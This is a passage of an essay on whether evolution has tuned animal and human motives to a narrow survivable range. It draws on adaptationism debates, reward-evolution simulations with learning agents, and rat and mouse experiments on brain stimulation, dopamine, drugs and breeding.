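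In this model, selection halves the average payoff without any error or delay. Each animal's motive is still as good as any other given how the rest behave. The model therefore shows that selection need not produce what is best for the group, but it doesn't undermine the claim that selection tunes individual motives. It also shows how two very different motives can have equal fitness. Bostrom and colleagues cite a proposal that sociopathy persisted among human ancestors in this way, because it was advantageous while it was rare.

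### What models of the best behaviour can show

Gould and Lewontin mainly criticised a way of arguing in which biologists divide an organism into traits, explain each trait as the best solution to some problem, and put every imperfection down to a trade-off with another trait. If one explanation fails, these biologists look for another of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute back to the nineteenth century.

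One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of a motive in mountain bluebirds. The biologist Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs on three occasions ten days apart, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates most on the first occasion. Barash inferred that selection had made males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin reply that the males may have attacked less later because they recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after laying, but did not. When Morton and colleagues repeated the study in eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. Morton's group then suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, which again explained the behaviour as an adaptation.

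The biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990. They argued that biologists use these models to test their understanding of the constraints on a trait, not to prove the trait optimal. Suppose a model predicts that a bee will leave a patch of flowers after 20 seconds, but bees stay for 26. The biologist may have left out the effort of flying with a heavy load. Including it could bring the prediction to 26 seconds, but Gould and Lewontin distrust this kind of repair. The repair becomes convincing only if the new model also predicts something else correctly, such as how long bees stay when the experimenter glues small weights to them.

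*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* also separates the use of optimality models from the belief that selection is the only important influence on evolution. But according to *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994), many modellers make the strong assumption that selection will overcome genetic and developmental limits on traits that are clearly important to reproduction, such as feeding behaviour. That assumption is more plausible for hunger than for a taste for music.

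Gould and Lewontin agree with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, and Parker and Maynard Smith concede that a successful model does not prove a trait optimal. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) argues that the debate continues partly because people confuse distinct positions. A biologist can find it useful to look for good design without believing that selection has brought most traits close to their best values. The narrow-range claim requires that selection has done this at least for motives, and the usefulness of looking for good design is not enough to show that it has.

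### False alarms and cliff edges

A motive can look badly tuned even when selection has tuned it well. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains this with his "smoke detector principle". People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that missed a real fire would be far worse. Nesse argues that selection has similarly set defences such as anxiety, vomiting and cough to give false alarms rather than miss real threats.

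His examples compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed danger. Suppose an animal at a waterhole hears a rustle that could be a lion. Running away costs 200 calories whether or not a lion is there. Staying when there is a lion costs the equivalent of 20,000 calories in injury or death. If the probability of a lion is p, the animal does better to run when

p × 20,000 > 200,

which means whenever p is above 1 per cent. An animal that hears 100 rustles, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a lion, should run every time, although about 98 of the runs will be for nothing. Running 100 times costs it 20,000 calories, while staying would cost 40,000 on average.

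Someone who watched the animal for a week might conclude that it was far too nervous, and a drug that calmed it would seem safe for a long time, because on most days there would be no lion. But the principle can justify any amount of anxiety if the lion is assumed to be dangerous enough, so it supports tuning only where somebody has measured the harm done by false alarms and by missed threats. It also justifies less anxiety where lions have become rare.

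Nesse's related idea of cliff-edged fitness explains why a well-set motive can leave some individuals badly off. Fitness rises with the strength of a trait up to an edge, then falls steeply. Suppose the number of young an animal raises in its lifetime equals its boldness score, up to a score of 10, but any bolder animal dies before it breeds. Genes set the average score, and chance differences in development spread individuals around it with a standard deviation of 1.

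| Average score set by genes | Animals over the edge | Average number of young |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 8.3 | 4.5% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 4.6 |

The best average is 8.3, and selection will favour genes that produce it even though about one animal in 22 passes the edge. Those animals inherited a setting no worse than their relatives' but were unlucky in how they developed. An average low enough to save nearly all of them would also have left fewer descendants.

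In this example, a large increase is far more dangerous than a large decrease. Raising every animal's score by 1.7 kills half of them, while lowering it by the same amount reduces the number of young by about 16 per cent and kills almost none of the animals. Lowering the score would cure an individual already over the edge. Anyone who assumes that raising and lowering a motive are equally dangerous could therefore badly misjudge the risk. Only data can show whether any particular human motive has such an edge.

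### Why have people not already evolved that way?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) use the limits of selection to test proposed changes to human beings. They ask why, if an intervention would be a real improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and it has three kinds of good answer.

The first is altered trade-offs, where a change that would have been harmful in the conditions where humans evolved is useful now. Stored fat once protected people from famine, but where food is always available it mostly damages health, so a drug that lowered the set point for appetite would meet the challenge. Attention may be another case. Someone easily distracted would have noticed predators sooner, but modern office work rewards long concentration. A drug that reduced the urge to sleep is harder to defend, because sleep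 has poorly understood functions besides saving energy.

The second answer is evolutionary incapacity, meaning that the change would have helped all along but selection could not produce it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of diamond teeth, which no organism seems able to grow. They warn that the trait itself must have been out of reach, not just the tool people would use to obtain it. For example, evolution could not have made a silicon implant that strengthens the urge to work, but it could have strengthened that urge by other means, so the challenge remains unanswered. A better case would be a change in two drives that helps only if both change at once. If people became much less afraid of heights, they would fall more often unless they also became much more careful with their feet, and the two mutations might never have arisen together.

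The third answer is value discordance, where a change lowers fitness but improves something people value more than fitness. People soon get used to good fortune, presumably because contentment would have made their ancestors complacent. A higher baseline of happiness could therefore have lowered fitness and still be good for the person who has it. Greater compassion might have led a forager to spare an enemy who later returned, or to help people who never repaid it. Someone who values the common good may welcome that mercy and unrepaid help.

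This answer requires a plausible account of the lost fitness. If nobody can say why people with a more pleasant or more generous motive would have had fewer descendants, the change may have a hidden harm, such as an illness that appears years later. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the test errs on the side of caution, because anyone who overestimates how well evolution has done will pass too few changes. That is reasonable, but passing the test removes only one kind of worry. They acknowledge that there may be more than one reason why selection did not favour a change, and that a drug can have side effects unrelated to the trait it alters.

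The test also depends on the direction of a change but not its size. A slight rise in happiness and an enormous one both meet the challenge, since complacency explains why neither evolved. But a slightly happier parent would still get up when the baby cries, while a parent in permanent bliss might not. The essay *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* makes the related point that an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, but one in chronic bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

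The essay mainly warns against inferring how strong a feeling is from the resources it supposedly uses up. It criticises the idea that selection makes suffering milder when the harm is common and hard to avoid, on the grounds that intense suffering then wastes resources and teaches the animal nothing. This might be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from learning to protect their legs. Most baby sea turtles also die young, but the survivors need their limbs for decades, so strong pain could still benefit them. Hunger mainly motivates rather than teaches. It has to continue until the animal eats, because an animal that got used to it would stop foraging.

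The mathematics behind such arguments has proved unreliable. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a proof that, under reasonable conditions, the average wild animal should suffer more than it enjoys. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found a mistake in the proof, and once they corrected it, the conclusion no longer followed. Calculations of how ambitious or fearful a human being ought to be call for the same caution. The warning doesn't rule out tuning altogether, since its point about hunger depends on selection having kept hunger strong enough to motivate eating.

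### Good or poor tuning, wide or narrow range

Even if both premises of the optimiser objection are true, they show only that tuning is poor. The range of behaviour an animal can survive depends on the consequences of that behaviour, not on how well selection has tuned the animal's motives. Good and poor tuning each occur with both wide and narrow ranges.

The urge to breathe is well tuned and has a narrow range. It grows as carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and in ordinary air it makes people breathe long before they run short of oxygen. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive lower their carbon dioxide, so they feel the urge too late and sometimes faint under water, which can drown them.

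The same need for oxygen also shows that a motive can be poorly tuned even when the survivable range is narrow. A person in a room full of nitrogen breathes out carbon dioxide as usual, so they feel little or no distress and can lose consciousness almost without warning. Pilots at high altitude face a similar danger and rely on masks and alarms. The poor tuning makes low oxygen more dangerous, and an added sense that detected it would be an improvement. Evolution's failure to optimise the motive therefore does not make it safe to ignore the limits of the range.

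When a motive is well tuned but has a wide range, selection has brought it close to its best value, but a large departure from that value does little harm. An example is a bird that does best at ten feeding trips an hour but nearly as well at five. A liking for calorie-free saccharin is poorly tuned but also has a wide range, since people can indulge it for years without much harm.

In practice, however, tuning and the width of the range influence each other, because selection corrects expensive errors faster than cheap ones. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in a drive is heritable in the way that matters for selection, and that the average lies some distance from the best value. On a bell-shaped fitness curve, selection closes a fraction

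0.3/(ω² + 1)

of the gap in each generation, where ω is the width of the curve in standard deviations. With a narrow peak of ω = 1, this is 15 per cent, and half the gap disappears in about four generations. With a broad peak of ω = 5, it is about 1.2 per cent, and the same correction takes about 60 generations, or 1,500 years.

Natural selection should therefore leave the largest errors where they least affect survival and reproduction, as long as the population has heritable variation and the environment stays the same. A motive that stayed poorly tuned through thousands of generations of stable conditions would be some evidence that the survivable range was wide. This inference is weak for people today because food, drugs, work and contraception have all changed within a few generations, too little time for selection to correct even many of the harmful errors.

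## Computer simulations in which reward functions evolve

Nobody can watch a reward system evolve in nature, but a computer can simulate hundreds of generations in a day. Most simulations of this kind have two loops. In the inner loop, each simulated animal, or agent, starts life with a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the outer loop, agents pass their reward functions to their offspring with small random mutations, so the reward functions of agents that leave more offspring spread. Offspring usually don't inherit what their parents learned, so each one has to learn for itself how to behave.

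Researchers repeat such a simulation several times with different random numbers. If only a narrow range of motives were compatible with survival, the surviving populations should all evolve similar reward functions. Similar reward functions would be only weak evidence of narrowness, since selection can also favour one that is only slightly better than others that allow survival. Very different reward functions in surviving populations would be stronger evidence against narrowness.

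In an early study, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. In their artificial world, learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. An animal's senses give it only indirect information about how well it is doing, and the review *Learning and evolution* cites this study as an example of how evolution might turn such information into a signal to learn from. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya later designed a way to evolve reward functions with only a few robots, each hosting many virtual agents that take turns. A different group gave the first direct account of what makes one reward function better than another.

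### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function by its results. In simplified notation,

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R.

R is the set of reward functions a given learner could have. A learner that uses one of them, r, in an environment drawn at random from those its species meets has a life history h with fitness F(h). E is the average over environments and chance events, and r* is the reward function with the highest average fitness. Suppose one reward function gives an animal 10 offspring in a wet valley and 2 in a dry one, while another gives 7 in both. If half the animals are born in wet valleys, the second is better, averaging 7 offspring against 6. If 80 per cent are, the first is better, averaging 8.4 against 7.

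A reward for fitness alone is always one of the candidates, so the best reward can never do worse than that one. Singh and colleagues wanted to know when it does better. Their first world is a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raises fitness and drinking does not, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. The food and water are in different corners for different agents, so each agent has to learn where they are. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, and the best one gave these rewards at each step:

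| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Agents did best with a penalty of exactly this size, and only a narrow range of penalties led to better results than ignoring thirst. If the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank often but ate too rarely.

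Of all the results from these simulations, this one looks most like the sharp peak in Koene's landscape. However, agents in this world cannot die of hunger or thirst. Outside the narrow range, they eat less over a fixed lifetime of 75,000 steps, which lowers their fitness. The peak also depends on how well they learn. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with enough time, an unchanging world and a good enough learning method, an agent could learn the fittest behaviour from a simple reward for fitness.

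A second world contains two boxes. To eat, an agent must open a closed box and take the food at the next step, or the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing an agent does during those steps can raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening boxes was the only way to reduce the punishment, so the agent kept opening them while they were empty and was ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues liken this to play. When the boxes held food from the start, the best reward for a half-open box was higher, 0.1 or 0.2.

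In a third world, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It cannot see the worm until it gets there, and after it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans its route with a faulty model of the world, in which food tends to stay where the bird last found it. With a reward for eating alone, the bird got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function added 0.147 for having eaten and

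0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

for any action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last did the same thing in the same place. With this reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms. Repeating an action after only two steps already brought it 0.49, more than three times the reward for a worm.

This bird gets much more reward from variety than from food, which makes up for its poor model, although the bird looks badly motivated if judged by its rewards alone. Unlike reward shaping, this reward permanently changes which behaviour is most rewarding. Someone who gave the bird a better memory might therefore have to change its rewards too. The same could apply to people who hope to enhance their intelligence without changing their motives.

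*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) proposes aligning an agent's reward directly with its fitness, so that learning could do what selection does. A programmer can do this because the computer can record which agents survive and reproduce. An animal has too few offspring to learn from them in this way.

None of the three grid-world experiments tests whether separate lineages would evolve the same reward function. Singh and colleagues searched a fixed set of candidates for the best performer, and such a search picks one even if hundreds of others come close. In the world with food and water, many of the 3,240 reward functions did better than any that depended on hunger alone.

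### A taste for movement and a taste for poison

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let births and deaths decide which reward functions spread. Their agents move around a walled area and eat the food they touch. Each has a store of energy, which rises by 1 with every piece of food and falls by 0.001 at every step, plus an amount that depends on how hard the agent pushes itself along. The risk of death grows as energy falls and as the agent ages. Agents with more energy are more likely to have a child, which takes 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of its reward function:

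reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × effort.

Both weights start near zero and can evolve to any value between −10 and 10. Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight for food and a negative one for effort, since effort uses energy.

After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The weight for effort was slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two, and both kinds of population survived under the same rules. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns, which have not yet found food and so have little else to learn from, but can make experienced adults waste energy.

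The evolved rewards also depended on how hard it was to find food:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Reward for food | Reward for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger area, sparser food | 5,718 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than in the baseline |
| Baseline | 6,310 | Positive, mostly large | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Food patch that moves around | 6,794 | Similar to the baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |
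| Food patch that stays in the centre | 74,318 | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Smaller area, denser food | 120,668 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear direction |

The smallest area was only 25 per cent smaller than the baseline, yet agents there lived 19 times as long. Selection had little effect on rewards where food was this easy to find, as one would expect if it corrects more harmful errors faster than less harmful ones. Where the food patch kept moving, effort came to have a similar effect on reward in all five runs, so the same motive was tightly constrained in some conditions and loosely constrained in others.

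In further runs, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food. One version gave only 0.2 units of energy, and the reward that evolved for it ranged from clearly negative to positive. Another version was poisonous and took energy away, yet in most runs agents evolved a positive reward for eating it. This liking for poison, which should be ruinous if the narrow-range claim is right, was tolerable because a piece of poison took away less energy than a normal piece of food supplied, and the agents liked normal food more.

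These runs cannot show that the different rewards were equally good. Agents that liked effort and agents that disliked it lived in separate populations, and one kind might have displaced the other if they had met.

### Living with predators

A later simulation did combine different motives. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators whose rewards also evolved. Prey could inherit a reward or punishment for seeing a predator nearby, and another for seeing other prey. A punishment for seeing predators works like fear, while a reward for seeing other prey draws prey into groups.

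Fear became the more common motive among prey in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong liking for company. But all five populations contained both kinds of prey. About halfway through one run, the population split into two families. Members of one mostly had a positive reward for seeing predators and lived in larger groups, while members of the other were more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The two families lived side by side for roughly 150 generations before the fearful one became more numerous.

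The fearful family's eventual lead suggests that the two sets of motives were not equally fit throughout. But a sharp fitness peak would have eliminated one of them much sooner. Kanagawa and Doya also suggest that differing from the majority can be an advantage, as in the hawk–dove game, which would help both kinds persist.

The predators' evolved rewards were sometimes dangerous to the whole population. Predators with the widest mouths, which caught prey most easily, often evolved a negative reward for eating. They still ate, because touching prey with the mouth is enough to eat it in this simulation. Kanagawa and Doya think this restraint may have kept the predators from using up their prey. In one run, predators had high rewards for eating and for seeing prey just before the prey population collapsed and the predators died out. Those rewards were self-defeating in the sense that the predators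 lost their descendants, although each predator with high rewards may have out-reproduced its neighbours until the prey ran short. This is a single run, and the collapse could have had other causes.

### When cooperation is rewarding in itself

In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) study whether selection would make cooperation pleasant for its own sake. In their model, each individual plays many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Each player therefore gains b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, and if only one cooperates, that player loses c and the other gains b. These payoffs determine how many offspring each player has, but players learn from inherited rewards, one for each of the four outcomes, which can differ from the payoffs. Players can settle permanently on an outcome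 only if both find it rewarding.

Dridi and Akçay call individuals Selfish if they enjoy only the outcomes in which they defect. Selfish individuals gain nothing from one another. Realistic individuals enjoy outcomes with positive payoffs and dislike those with negative payoffs. They learn to defect against Selfish individuals, and so lose nothing to them, but sometimes learn to cooperate with each other. A few Realistic individuals can therefore always spread among Selfish ones.

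A third type, Other-regard, enjoys cooperating even with a partner who defects. Suppose two Realistic partners settle on mutual cooperation 40 per cent of the time, while a Realistic and an Other-regard partner do so 70 per cent of the time. If b = 3 and c = 1, a rare Other-regard individual among Realistic ones gains 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 on average. The Realistic individuals gain 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from each other, so the Other-regard type spreads. If b is 1.5, the averages are 0.05 and 0.2, and the Other-regard type does not spread. Other-regard individuals can never take over completely, because a Realistic individual among them exploits some of its partners and gains more than they do.

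Dridi and Akçay also ran simulations in which the four rewards could evolve freely, and they sorted the results into 16 classes by which outcomes were pleasant and which unpleasant. Six classes each made up more than 10 per cent of the simulated time. In four of them, mutual cooperation was pleasant and being exploited was unpleasant. The Selfish class made up about 15 to 20 per cent of the time whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. It was the most common class when partners met for only ten rounds, which was too few for individuals in the other classes to learn.

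The population had one reward function at a time, which was replaced whenever a mutant with a different one spread. A readiness to cooperate is beneficial among other cooperators but can be harmful among exploiters, so fitness does not form a plateau here. The range of social motives that selection favours can therefore shift as the population changes, even if the physical environment stays the same.

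### What the designers decide

Most of these simulations fix an agent's reward function at birth, but in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures modify their own reward functions while they learn. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that was rewarding at first, and it responded appropriately to new items in its world. This is a counterexample to Koene's suggestion that a being able to rewrite its own rewards would become passive or destroy itself. It is a small one because the programmers built the modification process and the creatures live in a much simpler world than people do.

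Designers also decide how harsh a simulated world is. For their study of food and effort, Kanagawa and Doya set energy use at levels where no population died out in ten trial runs. When they raised the agents' basic energy use from 0.001 to 0.0015 units per step, 30 per cent of the populations died out, and at 0.002 units 90 per cent did. When they instead doubled the energy used for movement, all of them died out. A designer could have concluded that very few reward functions are compatible with survival by choosing harsher settings, or that almost any are by using only the smallest area. The width of the survivable range in a simulation therefore can't be used to estimate its width for people.

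The comparisons between evolved rewards also leave out populations that died out. In the predator simulation, Kanagawa and Doya had to run the world with the fastest-growing food 13 times to get five usable runs, because populations there often went extinct. If certain reward functions helped cause those extinctions, the surviving runs make evolved rewards look safer than they are.

The list of possible rewards also limits the results. In Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, an agent receives its food reward only when it eats, so it cannot wirehead. Its young need no care, so a parent that is indifferent to them loses nothing. These simulations therefore cannot test some of the most plausible ways a changed motive could be self-defeating.

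The designers also choose how much damage a hazard does. In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits, and each fall into a pit took 10 units of energy from an agent. In all five runs that avoided extinction, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits. Food had collected around the pits, and agents that went there could find enough to reproduce. Many died nearby, but some survived three or four falls. Agents in these worlds need about 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce, so a fall was a heavy loss but often not fatal. If each fall had taken 40 units, it would have killed almost any agent, and the positive reward for seeing pits would probably not have evolved.

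## Animal experiments and breeding that change motivation

An agent in Kanagawa and Doya's simulated worlds gets its food reward only by eating, but an experimenter can reward a rat without food by stimulating its brain through an implanted wire. Genetic changes, drugs and selective breeding can also change what an animal wants. If evolved reward systems are tuned to a narrow range of survival-compatible behaviour, animals whose motivation is shifted far from normal should die early or leave fewer young.

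### Rats that stimulate their own brains

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, found the most famous case by accident in 1953. He sent a half-second current into a rat's brain each time it walked into one corner of a box, and after the third shock the rat stayed there. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then described rats that repeatedly pressed a lever to deliver the current themselves.

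Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rats pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains up to 7,000 times an hour at some electrode sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Electrodes further forward had a weaker effect. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether the lever was available for one hour or all 24.

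Most psychologists at the time thought of reward as relief from a need. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a modern version of that idea, being too full eventually stops an animal from eating even very palatable food. An electrode in the brain gives the pleasure without filling the stomach, so fullness never stops the animal, which helps to explain why the stimulation is so hard to resist.

Hunger can even make brain stimulation more attractive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that food deprivation often raised rates of self-stimulation at sites that also control feeding. *Chronic food restriction enhances dopamine-mediated intracranial self-stimulation* (Gnazzo, Mourra and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in mice that could switch on their own dopamine cells with light. Dopamine is a chemical messenger central to wanting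 and to learning from reward. Outside the laboratory, a hungry animal that works harder for rewards will usually find more food, but an animal with an electrode can put the extra effort into pressing the lever for stimulation.

### How often the rats starved

The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) points out that no rats died in the original experiments of the 1950s. The popular story that rats with such a lever press it until they starve to death comes more from later tests, in which hungry rats had to choose between the current and their only meal of the day.

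Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy ran the best-known of these tests in 1965. Of ten rats with electrodes aimed at the hypothalamus, six spent most of the daily session stimulating themselves and almost ignored the food. The other four kept their weight, as did every rat with an electrode in the septal area, according to the abstract quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds (1970) described a similar test with food available for 45 minutes a day, and wrote that the rats would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

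Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, deprived 16 rats of water for 23½ hours a day. In the remaining half-hour, the rats could press one lever for water or another for electrical brain stimulation. Eight rats almost stopped drinking over the four days of the test. After a rest, the experimenters repeated the procedure with food, and the same eight almost stopped eating. The other eight kept pressing for food and water at a steady rate.

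The rats neglected food because they preferred the current, not because they had lost their hunger. Sadowski had suggested that self-stimulation made dogs feel full, since they refused attractive food afterwards. To test whether this explained the rats' behaviour, Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat stimulated itself and later delivered the same pattern of current automatically, with only the food or water lever working. The rats ate and drank about as much as usual.

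All the rats that deprived themselves had the electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a dense tract of reward fibres, or in the area where that tract converges. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The self-depriving rats had also pressed faster for current before the test began, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the electrode's site from the effect of the reward's strength. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, however, 18 underfed rats with electrodes in the same bundle chose between a weaker current and sugar pellets. They either preferred the sugar or had no preference, depending on the frequency of the current and the amount of sugar.

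How rats divide their time between brain stimulation, food and water depends as much on the daily schedule as on the electrode. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964), one rat had a working lever day and night for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in all, and was still pressing when the test ended. It must have stopped to drink, because no rat lives for 20 days without water. In *Effects of heroin on lever pressing for intracranial self-stimulation, food and water* (Koob, Spector and Meyerhoff, 1975), rats with constant access to three levers pressed for food and water as well as for current. Brain stimulation can also increase eating. In *An animal model of excessive eating* (Wilson and Cantor, 1987), well-fed rats received the current only at intervals and always had mash available, and 14 of the 19 overate heavily.

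A short feeding period can also endanger rats with normal brains if they have a running wheel. *Self-Starvation in the Rat* (Boakes, 2007) describes an experiment in which Routtenberg and Kuznesof gave ten ordinary rats an hour of food a day and unlimited use of a wheel. The rats ran more and more as they lost weight, and within 14 days the experimenters had to remove all ten to save them. Rats on the same schedule without a wheel adapted to it. In one of Boakes's own experiments, six of eight rats given dry food lost so much weight that he removed them. None of the eight given wet mash lost that much, although they ran just as far.

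So a rat can choose a strong current at the right site over food and water, and would probably die if left in that situation. This is good evidence for self-defeat in the sense of losing one's life. But it happened in roughly half the rats with suitable electrodes, and only when they had the same short period for both food and current. A rat's normal urge to run in a wheel was just as dangerous under a similar schedule. Some wild animals also have limited time to eat, such as shorebirds that can feed only while the tide is out. Still, a change in motivation that can be fatal to an animal with half an hour a day to eat can be survivable if it has all day.

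### Too little dopamine and too much

Genetic engineering can change how strongly an animal wants things. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported on mice whose dopamine cells could not make dopamine. The pups were normal at birth, but after a few weeks they hardly moved and stopped eating and drinking. Without treatment they died. Minutes after an injection of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, they became active and ate more than ordinary mice. With regular injections they grew almost normally.

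Dopamine-deficient mice could still enjoy food in some sense. Palmiter and Claire Cannon later found that the mice preferred sweetened water to plain. But they lacked the drive to go and get enough food to survive. Without that drive, an animal dies with food a few centimetres away, which is a clear experimental case of a lethal change in motivation.

However, dopamine loss usually stops rats from eating only when it is almost total. In the 1970s, Michael Zigmond and Edward Stricker used a toxin to destroy dopamine fibres in adult rats. Rats that lost nearly all their dopamine stopped eating and drinking, but those that kept a modest fraction usually fed themselves, because the surviving cells released more of it. Many of the worst-affected rats began eating again after weeks of tube-feeding.

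Moderately raised dopamine does much less harm. Susana Peciña, Xiaoxi Zhuang and colleagues studied mice with only a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears away released dopamine, which left them with about 70 per cent more dopamine outside the cells. The mice survived, and they ate and drank more than other mice and ran more directly to a sweet reward, stopping less on the way. They wanted food more, but their facial reactions to sugar suggested that they did not enjoy it more.

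Mice with none of the protein that clears dopamine are worse off. They are very active, stay small and cannot produce milk, so their pups would starve without a foster mother. But dopamine also suppresses the hormone that starts milk production, so their failure as mothers is at least partly hormonal rather than motivational. The same caution applies to brain drugs, because a chemical that changes motivation usually has other effects in the body.

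These experiments suggest that survival in the laboratory hardly changes across a wide range of dopamine levels, then drops steeply when dopamine almost disappears. The exact width of that range is uncertain because the lesion experiments measured dopamine stored in tissue, while the studies of raised dopamine measured it outside the cells. The experiments also didn't compare how many descendants these animals and normal ones left when competing with each other.

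### Cocaine, heroin and something better to do

Drugs can overwhelm motivation without surgery on the reward system. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to intravenous cocaine or heroin for 30 days. The rats on cocaine took it in binges, stopped grooming and lost up to 47 per cent of their body weight, and 90 per cent of them died. Of the rats on heroin, 36 per cent died, although as a group they kept their weight and went on grooming.

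The heroin deaths are therefore poor evidence that the rats neglected themselves. The cocaine deaths are harder to interpret, because cocaine suppresses appetite and can cause fatal seizures even in an animal that never sought it. In 1995 Steven Dworkin and colleagues separated the two effects by connecting rats in groups, so that whenever one rat pressed for cocaine, a partner with no control over the drug received the same dose. More of the passive partners died than of the rats that pressed. Cocaine's toxicity must account for many of the deaths, and a changed motive contributes mainly by making the animal take more of the drug.

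The rats in Bozarth and Wise's study also had little else to do. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose, several times a day, between a dose of cocaine and a short drink of water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and many rats with a history of escalating cocaine use also switched to saccharin.

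The result shows that rats do not always prefer cocaine to other rewards. It doesn't show that they chose wisely, since saccharin contains no calories. The rats also had to wait between choices, which matters because Ahmed's group later found that rats still under the influence of cocaine took more of it. A rat that can take doses in quick succession, as Bozarth and Wise's rats could, is at much greater risk than one that has to wait.

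In 2018 experiments by Marco Venniro and colleagues, rats that had learned to take methamphetamine or heroin could press a lever for the drug or open a door to spend a minute with another rat. They almost always chose the other rat, even after long training with the drug and even when they met the researchers' criteria for addiction. When the researchers delayed access to the other rat or paired it with a foot shock, many rats went back to the drug. An intense new reward is therefore less dangerous to an animal that has a good alternative readily available, and keeping it available may protect the animal without any further change to its brain.

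### Breeding new motives

Surgery and drugs change an animal within its lifetime, while breeding changes motives over generations and can push them beyond the range found in the original population. If breeders raise the average strength of a drive by 0.3 standard deviations per generation, after 20 generations the average will be six standard deviations above where it started. Only about one animal in a billion in the original population would have had so strong a drive.

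Theodore Garland and colleagues have bred mice for running since the early 1990s. They started with eight lines of house mice and gave each young adult a running wheel for six days. In four lines they bred from the mice that ran furthest on the last two days, and in the other four they chose parents without regard to running. After ten generations the selected mice ran about 75 per cent further than the others, and eventually they ran 2.5 to 3 times as far. The lines have continued for more than 80 generations.

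Part of this change is physical, since the selected mice also have greater endurance, but their motivation seems to differ too. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), which raises dopamine, made control mice run more but selected mice run less. The selected lines also stopped improving after roughly 20 generations, although the breeders kept choosing the fastest. This may be because mice even more motivated to run would be less healthy or fertile, or because the useful genetic variation ran out. Researchers have not settled which.

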